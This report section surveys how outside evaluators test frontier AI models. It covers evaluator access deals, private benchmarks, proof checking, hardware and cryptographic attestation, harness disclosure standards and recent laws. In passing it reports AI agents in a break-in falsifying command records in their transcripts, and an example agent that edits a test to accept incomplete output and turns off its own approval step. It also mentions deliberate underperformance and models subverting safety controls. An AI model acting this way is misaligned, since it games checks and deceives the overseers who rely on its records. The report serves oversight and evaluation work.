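Confidentiality terms can restrict evaluators more than money does. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. According to its unnamed sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it was seeking only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

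*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. A delay makes sense when attackers could exploit the finding, such as a flaw in a safeguard, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that a published score was too high.

Evaluators also learn from conversations with staff. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

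### Have the embedded evaluators started?

An *embedded* evaluator works inside the company, often for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model can't catch problems that arise earlier, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo does embedded evaluations itself, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but the break-in did happen during internal testing.

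On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was already receiving such access. McCandlish describes this arrangement as separate from METR's study of research acceleration.

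Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

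Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. It is developing three tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. A favourable report from SecureBio would be weaker evidence than one from METR, because readers couldn't be sure that Anthropic would have let it publish an unfavourable one.

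OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November:

| Evaluator | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models try to subvert safety controls | Six people for four months, with selected models and staff |
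| Transluce | Assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives early December as the start of its access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo did not say when its pilot would begin. As of late November, METR's work at Anthropic is therefore the clearest case of a company putting a pledge into practice.

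Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's team members, decides on requests for more access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It will report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders need those results most because they can't test the models themselves.

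Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such disclosures "meta-transparency". Readers still don't get the missing evidence, but they can see where it is missing.

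Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms don't meet the September pledge, and thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

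More time on site would also help. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI. The researchers had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

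Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Even complete access wouldn't solve this problem.

### Private test sets

A benchmark's owner can check a capability without seeing the developer's tools. The owner keeps the tasks and answers private, sends the questions to the model through the developer's API, grades the responses and publishes the score. Because the answers never leave the owner's computers, they can't easily end up in training data. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks for this reason.

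The questions still pass through the developer's servers, so ARC Prize sends its Semi-Private games only to companies that agree not to retain them. Outsiders can't confirm that a company keeps this promise. A developer can also submit many versions and publish only the best score, which creates the same kind of selection bias as on Chatbot Arena, even if the developer never sees the answers. The test's owner can prevent this by limiting submissions or publishing all the scores.

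The benchmark's owner usually controls the harness, budget and grader, so its scores allow a fairer comparison between models than the table a developer publishes at launch. But, as with any closed model, the owner can't see what the developer's server adds to the prompt or which version of the model it runs. The owner's harness also differs from the developer's, so its result can't explain why the two scores differ.

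Secrecy makes faults in a test harder to find. Anyone can inspect the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but with a private set, readers depend on the owner to look for faults. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath more than a year and a half after introducing it. A private set must also be independent of the company whose model it tests, and that independence was in doubt when OpenAI tested o3 on FrontierMath.

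### Checking the output instead of the process

Some claims can be verified without a test set because anyone can check what the model produced. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check each step.

A reader can check one of OpenAI's Lean proofs by downloading the file and running the checker, without access to the model or its harness. Such formal proofs can also save mathematicians a lot of work. Andrew Wiles' 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 129 pages and took months to verify. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic has since translated it into Lean, so a computer can now verify it.

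A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. Suppose the theorem covers all even numbers, but the Lean version covers only even numbers that are also odd. No such numbers exist, so the Lean statement is trivially true and Lean would accept the proof. The manuscripts without Lean proofs take more work to check. OpenAI warns that they could contain errors, so mathematicians have to read them in full.

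A correct proof also leaves open how the model found it. Suppose each manuscript solves one problem, and each attempt costs $50:

| Problems attempted | Success rate | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72.2% | $69 |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | $6,925 |

The 722 proofs would be identical in both cases, yet the first model would be far more useful to a mathematician. Lean also can't show whether people chose promising problems, supplied the main idea or discarded bad attempts. To support a claim about how often the model succeeds, a developer would have to publish the list of problems before starting and report the result of every attempt.

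*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems return answers together with proofs that a computer can check. This requires someone to define a correct answer in formal terms, which is possible for a theorem or a circle packing but not for "safe to release". Such proofs also can't establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because no single output demonstrates that.

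### Proving which model and program ran

Users of an API usually can't tell which model answered them. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, give the example of a dishonest provider that replaces an expensive model with a cheaper one. Readers of a benchmark score have a similar problem, and *attestation* could solve it with secure hardware:

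1. The developer publishes digests of the model and harness, and the benchmark's owner publishes digests of the tasks and grader. The contents stay private.
2. A secure chip measures the software as it loads. If the measurements match the digests, the server gets the keys to decrypt the files.
3. The test runs in protected memory that the server's operator can't read.
4. The hardware signs a record of the digests and the score, which anyone can verify with the manufacturer's public key.

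The tasks would stay hidden from the developer, and the harness from the benchmark's owner. Some components already exist. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs described a system, which they called "just a sketch", that measures each stage of a server's start-up and releases keys only if the measurements match, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware. NVIDIA says its H100 chips' protections do not cover "sophisticated physical attacks", which matters here because the developer may own the server and have both the opportunity and a motive to tamper with it. Running the test in an independent data centre would reduce this risk. Charnock and colleagues also mention the practical obstacle that current systems of this kind need all parties online at the same time.

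#### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* doesn't require trusting the hardware. The developer publishes a digest of the model, runs the model, and produces a mathematical proof that this model turned a given input into a given output. Anyone can verify the proof without learning the weights.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a long agent test would be impractical. The 82 offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0, at 250 steps each, would need 20,500 proofs even if each step needed only one. Producing them one after another would take about 214 days, and larger models would take longer. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system that covers a language model's whole computation.

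*TOPLOC* takes less computation than methods that produce a full proof. As the model generates text, the system records small fingerprints of its internal calculations. A second party later repeats the calculations and checks the results against the fingerprints, which takes much less computing time than the original run. In the paper's own experiments, this detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The second party needs a copy of the model, so the method suits open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b when several companies serve it. For a closed model, only an evaluator whom the model's developer trusts with the weights could do the check.

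zkLLM, DeepProve and TOPLOC verify the model's calculations, but an agent's score also depends on the harness, the programs it operates and the grader. Secure hardware could in principle cover all of these on one machine, which makes it the more realistic option for agent tests.

#### A valid signature on a bad test

Attestation can show that a program produced a score, but not that the program measures what the developer claims. If the grader rejects every solution that lacks a `get_annotation` function, the hardware will still sign the resulting score. A developer could also run a safety test with a weak harness and a small budget and still get a valid signature, or run 50 attested tests and publish only the best result.

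Selective reporting is the easiest of these to prevent. The developer could register the digests and the number of runs in advance, so readers would notice a missing result. Someone still has to inspect the harness and grader, at least in confidence, to judge them.

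## Writing a report that others can check: the proposed disclosure standards

Most readers have only the developer's report, because they will never inspect a harness in confidence or receive a signed record of a run. Several groups have proposed voluntary standards for what such a report should contain. Some focus on the test and the conclusion, and others on the harness.

### What each proposal covers

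STREAM, the standard that Reed and colleagues applied to three system cards, is for benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. A developer that follows it reports six kinds of information:

- *Threat*: the danger the test relates to, the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and an example question with a response.
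- *Grading*: the number and type of questions, the scoring method, and how well graders agree with each other.
- *Elicitation*: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the methods testers used to draw out the model's ability.
- *Performance*: average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- *Baseline*: how people did on the test, or why a comparison with people would be unsuitable.
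- *Interpretation*: the conclusion, the results that would have disproved it, predictions for future models, any notable disagreements, and how long the company had to study the results before release.

McCaslin and colleagues assess only the reporting, so a poor test can meet every criterion if the developer describes it fully. When a detail could help an attacker, they want the developer to show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. They concede that even a very detailed report may not allow replication if the harness is private. Version 1 of their standard was still current in October 2025, when Reed and colleagues published their comparison.

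OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators ends with a shorter list of what to report, which applies to any subject: the claim, the content of the test, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. The system includes the harness, tools, reasoning setting and safeguards. The budget covers turns, tokens, retries, time and cost. For the validity checks, evaluators should explain how they looked for problems such as cheating, refusals, contamination and deliberate underperformance, and how confirmed cases affected the score.

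OpenAI qualifies the list with "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which leaves a developer free to withhold almost anything. OpenAI also wrote the list for evaluations done by others. Its own launch page for GPT-6 Astra, published about three months later, doesn't disclose the harness or tools used for the OSWorld 2.0 score.

#### Describing the harness

Zhang and colleagues propose a *Harness Card* so that readers can tell whether a difference between two scores comes from the model, the harness or their combination. Its seven parts cover where the program runs and its limits, the tools, the handling of context, the loop and its retries, the logs, the checks on output, and the permissions. They also want anyone who compares models on long tasks to use one harness for all of them or to vary the harness deliberately. The smallest comparison that varies the harness runs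 two models in two harnesses.

They filled in a seven-line card for the full harness from their own experiment, including a limit of 50 steps, a context of 32,000 tokens, and up to three attempts when a tool fails. Their complete specification of the same harness has 25 rows, a level of detail they consider necessary to reproduce the experiment. But neither version contains the text of a prompt or the names of the tools, so an outsider would have to guess how the harness prompted the model to check itself at each step. Tool names matter too, as Mavrin found with the gpt-oss models.

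A separate proposal with almost the same name, HarnessCard, is a reporting template that developers fill in once, when they publish. Gertler and colleagues call it the closest forerunner of their own specification, which appeared in October 2026, but criticize it for putting permissions and sandboxing, the technical barriers around the agent, in a single field. The two can fail separately. An agent may delete files it had no permission to touch without ever leaving its sandbox, and a strict approval rule can't contain an agent that has already escaped.

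Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checks and logs, and the runtime that handles retries and time limits. For each release, the developer would describe all eight, name the model, and list which parts can change. For each run, the developer would record the starting configuration, any important changes, and the final configuration and outcome.

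The run records matter because some agents can edit their own harness, and a description written at release would not include those changes. In one of the paper's examples, an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then switches off the approval step for that tool.

As an example, the researchers filled in the release fields for Anthropic's Claude Code from public documentation. Claude Code doesn't produce the three run records automatically. The evidence behind the eight components comes from coding agents, and the researchers treat applying the components to other agents as a hypothesis. They expect adoption to come mainly through leaderboards and large buyers that demand a record.

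#### General guides

Reuel and colleagues released Evaluation Cards together with their survey of published results. They reviewed 52 papers and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff, then sorted the recommendations into five stages, from designing a test to publishing the result. Evaluation Cards comes with a working online tool that flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, shows who reported each score, and warns when two scores may not be comparable.

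It also traces each score to an exact test. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to one subset of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Every field is optional because the team believes long forms have discouraged people from using earlier standards.

Canada's guidance is a blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the federal department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It recommends that evaluators report at least the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflict of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation.

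The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from researchers at Princeton, argues that accuracy alone is not enough and urges NIST to make reliability a separate goal of testing.

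The draft was apparently still the latest version in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a guide that builds on it and links to it. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), leaves agent tests and the interpretation of results to other documents. But one of its rules would help anyone checking an agent score: evaluators who revise their setup as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

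### Comparing the proposals field by field

The table compares six of the proposals. "Yes" means the proposal names the item as something to report. "Partly" means it covers some of the item, or a broader category that includes it.

| Item | STREAM | OpenAI's list | Harness Card | Eight-component record | Evaluation Cards | Canada's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | No | No | No | No | Optional | No |
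| Tools | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional | Partly |
| Prompts | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Optional | Yes |
| Budget | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Optional | No |
| Grader | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Optional | Yes |
| Transcripts | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Optional | No |
| Results per task | No | No | No | Partly | Optional | No |
| Validity checks | Partly | Yes | No | No | Optional | Partly |

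All six groups agree that readers need some account of the setup as well as the model name and score. Several also accept that the most sensitive parts may stay secret. Gertler and colleagues, for example, would let a developer keep its code and prompts private if it preserves them and publishes digests of them, so that an authorized reviewer can later confirm which versions it used.

The proposals complement each other. OpenAI's list is best on budgets and validity checks, STREAM and Canada's guidance are best on the grader, and the two harness proposals are best on tools and context. A developer who followed only the Harness Card could leave out the system prompt and say nothing about contamination.

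None of the six proposals requires a developer to publish its harness code, complete transcripts or results for each task. The results would be the easiest to add, and an outsider could use them to run a paired test. Gertler and colleagues want the outcome of each run recorded, but not necessarily published.

Transcripts are harder to release because they can contain test questions, private prompts or dangerous instructions. They can also be inaccurate. During the Hugging Face break-in, agents shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. Gertler and colleagues report that an independent investigation found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. They therefore want the harness to store its records where the agent can't edit them, and someone to compare those records with independent observations.

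A complete description of a harness can still mislead readers if the developer tried ten and described only the best one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not solve this problem. The international network's rule about recording each revision would help if the evaluator publishes the record.

### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues do require public code and prompts, but only when releasing them is safe. Their proposal covers papers that make safety claims about leading models at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Authors would list every such claim and describe the model version, test environment and harness behind it. They would then assign each claim to one of three tiers:

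| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release creates no material risk | Prompts, code, grading rules, data or a substitute, model identifiers and instructions for a rerun | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for the redactions | Strong conclusions with stated limits |
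| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim and the reasons why neither of the other tiers will work | Background information only |

Authors can keep a restricted claim in their paper, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this rule "right-scaling the claim". It is the most useful part of the proposal because any developer or reader can apply it without waiting for NeurIPS.

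#### One claim from each tier

The Oxford team illustrated the tiers with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper contains one claim of each kind, and each claim exposes a weakness in the scheme.

The public claim is that safety training changed Frontier-7B's refusal rate on a public set of dangerous requests from 71% to 94%. The team writes that training "reduces" the rate, but readers can spot this error because the public figures show an increase. Anyone with the prompts, grading rules and model could also test the result. But the public tier requires an identifier of the model version and doesn't clearly require access to the model. If the developer never released Frontier-7B, the paper could be labeled "Publicly Reproducible" even though no outsider could reproduce the result.

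In the invented example for the controlled tier, the authors claim that Frontier-7B does not exceed a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The panel receives the prompts, grading rules, scores and access to the model. It finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, but has reservations because the authors did not account for grading errors, test the model in an agent harness, or check whether it recognized that it was being tested.

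The first reservation could overturn the claim. The grading model disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 answers. Suppose the threshold is 10% dangerous answers and the grading model counted 5%. If every disagreement was a dangerous answer that the model marked as safe, the real rate would be about 13%. The panel should ask for this calculation before approving the claim.

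The second reservation calls for narrower wording, such as "below the threshold when answering single prompts without tools". The panel asks for an added statement of limits, but the invented paper's title still says that training brought the model "Below Critical Capability Threshold", and many people will read only the title.

The restricted claim is that 90 days of monitoring after deployment suggested no escalation of incidents. The authors present it as context, as the rules require. It could not have justified the original release, because the monitoring came afterwards. But the authors don't explain why a confidential panel couldn't see the monitoring records, so this claim may belong in the controlled tier. Reviewers would need to insist on an explanation, because otherwise authors could avoid scrutiny just by weakening their language.

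#### What the tiers would not reach

The scheme is a proposal, not NeurIPS policy. In the first year, reviewers would check only the list of claims and their scope. A confidential panel of five to seven people would then handle at most five papers per review cycle as a trial. The team estimates 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper.

Most safety claims that affect a release appear in system cards, which companies publish without peer review. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies still submit important work to NeurIPS for the legitimacy it gives. That may be true of research papers, but it wouldn't have changed what Anthropic had to show about Claude Mythos Preview. The scheme also excludes plain scores that authors don't use to argue for safety, so Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 would be exempt.

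### Objections to disclosure

Developers have some good reasons to keep a harness's code private, but those reasons don't always justify withholding a description of it.

| Objection | Does it justify withholding the code? | Does it justify withholding a description? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes, if the harness would strengthen an attack | Only the details that reveal the attack |
| Commercial secrecy | Often | Only for unusual methods |
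| Training on released tests | No, only the tasks and answers | No |
| Cost | Sometimes, if the code depends on internal systems | No |
| Weekly changes | No | No |

The UK AI Security Institute built a harness to attack GPT-5.5's safeguards that kept a jailbreak working over many turns, and publishing it would have given attackers a finished tool. ISED recommends giving such material only to trusted bodies with a role in safety, such as the developer or a government institute, and offering the public a general account, perhaps with made-up examples. Part of the description may also have to stay private, since a precise account of a jailbreak is nearly as useful as the code. But an attacker learns little from the model version, the number of requests or the grader's error rate, and misuse is hardly a concern for a test of spreadsheet work.

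**Commercial secrecy.** Gertler and colleagues accept that even a description can expose design choices a company considers proprietary. They point to the software bill of materials, which became part of US government policy under an executive order. It lists a program's components, which makes the supply chain easier to audit without disclosing everything about the software. Their Claude Code example shows that a company may already publish much of the description in its product manuals.

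The objection is stronger for a private research harness. A company with a new way to summarize long conversations, for example, could disclose that its harness summarizes at 150,000 tokens and always keeps the last ten steps, without revealing the method. If it won't disclose even that much, it should present the score as a result for its whole private system, since customers may not be able to get the same performance from the model.

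Once a benchmark is public, developers may train on it by accident or use it to generate similar training problems. ISED recommends keeping part of each benchmark private, which also helps detect contamination. If a model solves 80% of the public tasks but only 60% of equally hard private ones, contamination is a likely cause. A small private sample won't remove the temptation to train on the public tasks, so ISED suggests that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion, although evaluators still disagree about how much.

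Someone other than the developer can also run the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary NIST program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. NIST warns against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few tasks. Such outside testing doesn't justify withholding the harness unless its prompts or files contain answers.

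The expense of testing is a good reason to run fewer tests, but not to omit the settings of the tests a company did run. Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses, twice each on 100 tasks, for $215.79 in total, or about 12 cents an attempt, while a single run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $17,000. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full list of safety claims would take authors several hours. A harness can export most of its own settings, which saves time and avoids copying errors. Preparing internal code for outsiders can take far more work, and a small team may reasonably decline to do it.

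A published score comes from a particular version of the harness, so readers need a description of only that version, even if the developer improves the harness every week and the description is soon out of date. Frequent changes make the version number and date more important, because even the developer may be unable to recreate the setup a few months later. If the harness changes during the test, the developer also needs to record what changed and when.

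### A model disclosure

The disclosure below combines the most useful parts of these proposals. The company, model, harness and results are invented. The benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which has many flawed tests but is easy for anyone to download.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | Example-1 solves 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt (95% interval: 57.2% to 65.2%). The score is not a comparison with other models. |
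| Model | example-1-2026-10-01, through the public API, 5 to 7 October 2026 |
| Tasks | All 500. The file containers.csv gives the digest of each container. |
| Harness | RepairLoop 2.3. At each step, it sends the model the whole conversation, including earlier reasoning, and runs one tool call. It repeats failed API requests up to five times. |
| Long conversations | At 150,000 tokens, the model replaces everything except the system prompt, the issue and the last ten steps with a summary. Prompt: "Summarize the files changed, test results and remaining problems." |
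| Tools | `shell(command)` returns the exit code and output, cutting the middle if the output exceeds 20,000 characters. `edit(path, old, new)` replaces text that occurs exactly once. `submit()` ends the attempt. |
| System prompt | "Fix the issue below in the repository at /testbed. Do not change existing tests. Run relevant tests, then call submit." The issue text follows. |
| Stopping rule | Submission, 150 steps, 2 million tokens or 60 minutes. The harness then grades the code as it stands. A malformed tool call returns an error and counts as a step. |
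| Sampling | High reasoning effort, temperature 1, at most 16,000 tokens per response. Three runs, one attempt per task in each, averaged. |
| Average use | 41 steps, 640,000 tokens (including text sent again at each step), 11 minutes and $0.95 per attempt; $1.55 per solved task |
| Computer | Four processor cores and 8 GB of memory per container |
| Grader | The public SWE-bench grader, unchanged. The file grader.txt gives its exact version. |
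| Results | 304, 307 and 307 tasks solved. The file results.csv lists the outcome and cause of failure for every attempt. |
| Failures | 582 of 1,500 attempts: 471 failed the tests, 63 reached the step limit, 30 reached the token limit, 12 changed nothing, and 6 had server errors |
| Validity checks | No internet access and no later project history in the containers. Two people read 60 random successes and found 2 in which the model recalled the original fix. These still count as successes. |
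| Versions tried | Four, on 50 practice tasks from outside the benchmark. No changes after the first full run. |
| Withheld | Harness code, for commercial reasons. An outside reviewer, paid by the developer, compared it with this description and found no important differences. |

This would count as disclosed on all ten inventory items, although the code is private. A programmer could build the loop from the table, try it on a few tasks, and then run all 500 once for about $475. The result would be a replication, but the description might still omit something that affects the score.

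The results file would help the programmer find the omission. If the new harness reached the token limit in 100 of 500 attempts, compared with about 10 in each run of the original, the programmer should first check how the new harness summarizes long conversations. If the attempts ended in similar ways but the scores differed, the programmer should check the prompt and tools next.

For a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer would leave out the tasks and any prompts that could help an attacker. It would also state the danger threshold, the reason for choosing it, and which outside body had seen the withheld material. If no outside body had seen it, the developer could still report the score, but should not use that score to claim that the model is below the threshold.

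## What laws and company commitments require developers to disclose

Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk tests and give some records to officials, but no law in these places requires a developer to publish a disclosure as complete as the one above. From 2028, Illinois will also require the largest developers to let an independent auditor inspect the evidence. The publication requirements concern catastrophic or systemic risk, so OpenAI can publish a capability score such as Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 without explaining how it ran the test.

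### The European Union: details for the regulator

The EU's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Article 53 and Annex XI also require them to keep technical documentation of their evaluation strategies, criteria, metrics and results and, where applicable, of how the system's software components fit together. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it.

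A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. That chapter is much more specific than the Act about how to run a test:

- *Rigour*: evaluations must be valid and reproducible, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Developers can show this through independent reproduction, for example, or by securely giving the AI Office their evaluation code and methods.
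- *Elicitation*: the test setup should match what a realistic attacker could build, and the tools the model will have in use.
- *Outside evaluators*: qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer searched for evaluators and could not find any.
- *Model Report*: the developer describes its tests, results and reasons for releasing the model. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

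An official could use these samples to spot a weak test. In the earlier example, a model scored 18% on simulated attacks, against a danger threshold of 30%. If several of the sampled attempts ended because the model ran out of tokens, the official would have good reason to ask for another run with a higher token limit.

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. Signatories publish a summary for the public only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards. A developer can therefore meet the Code of Practice's standard of reproducibility even if the public cannot repeat its tests. Giving the evaluation code only to the AI Office counts as controlled disclosure in this report.

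Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could include a description of the harness. If that isn't enough, the Commission or independent experts it appoints can evaluate the model, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

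The Act doesn't require the Commission to announce its requests for information, and officials must keep what they receive confidential. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the Commission has used this power.

### California and New York: a summary for the public

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on *large* frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this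 report if it includes the same information. Smaller frontier developers must report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

SB 53 lets a developer make redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't give outside researchers a right to see the unredacted information.

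These redaction rules have little effect on whether a developer discloses a private harness, because the law requires only a summary. The developer with the 18% score could write that its model "completed fewer simulated attacks than our danger threshold" and leave out the harness and budget. It would not have to justify the omission, because it would not have redacted anything.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. If the developer knew that a better harness and a larger budget had raised the score to 38%, its summary might break this rule. But an outsider would have trouble discovering the higher score.

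CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects the bill's digests, shows that an earlier draft would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The draft would also have required annual independent audits from 2030, a date the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has neither requirement.

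New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required framework and transparency report as identical to California's. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* differs slightly, because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, including danger thresholds and the use of outside evaluators. This wording may produce fuller explanations, but the developer still publishes only summaries of the tests. The redaction rules are the same as California's.

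A more important difference is that New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could therefore try to require developers to disclose details of their harnesses without a new law, though a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

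Developers also send officials in both states summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. Both states exempt the summaries from public records requests. Officials could learn from the summaries about a model that outsiders have never seen, but neither law requires developers to attach the test records or the harness.

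Penalties under New York's law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can sue for them, so a researcher who suspects a summary is misleading can't sue under the law to obtain the evidence.

### Illinois: an auditor who can see the unredacted text

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies mandatory independent audits as the most significant difference between SB 315 and the other two state laws. Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

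Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, keep the material confidential, take no notes, and make no copies. These limits protect trade secrets, but a ban on notes would make it hard to check a harness of several thousand lines.

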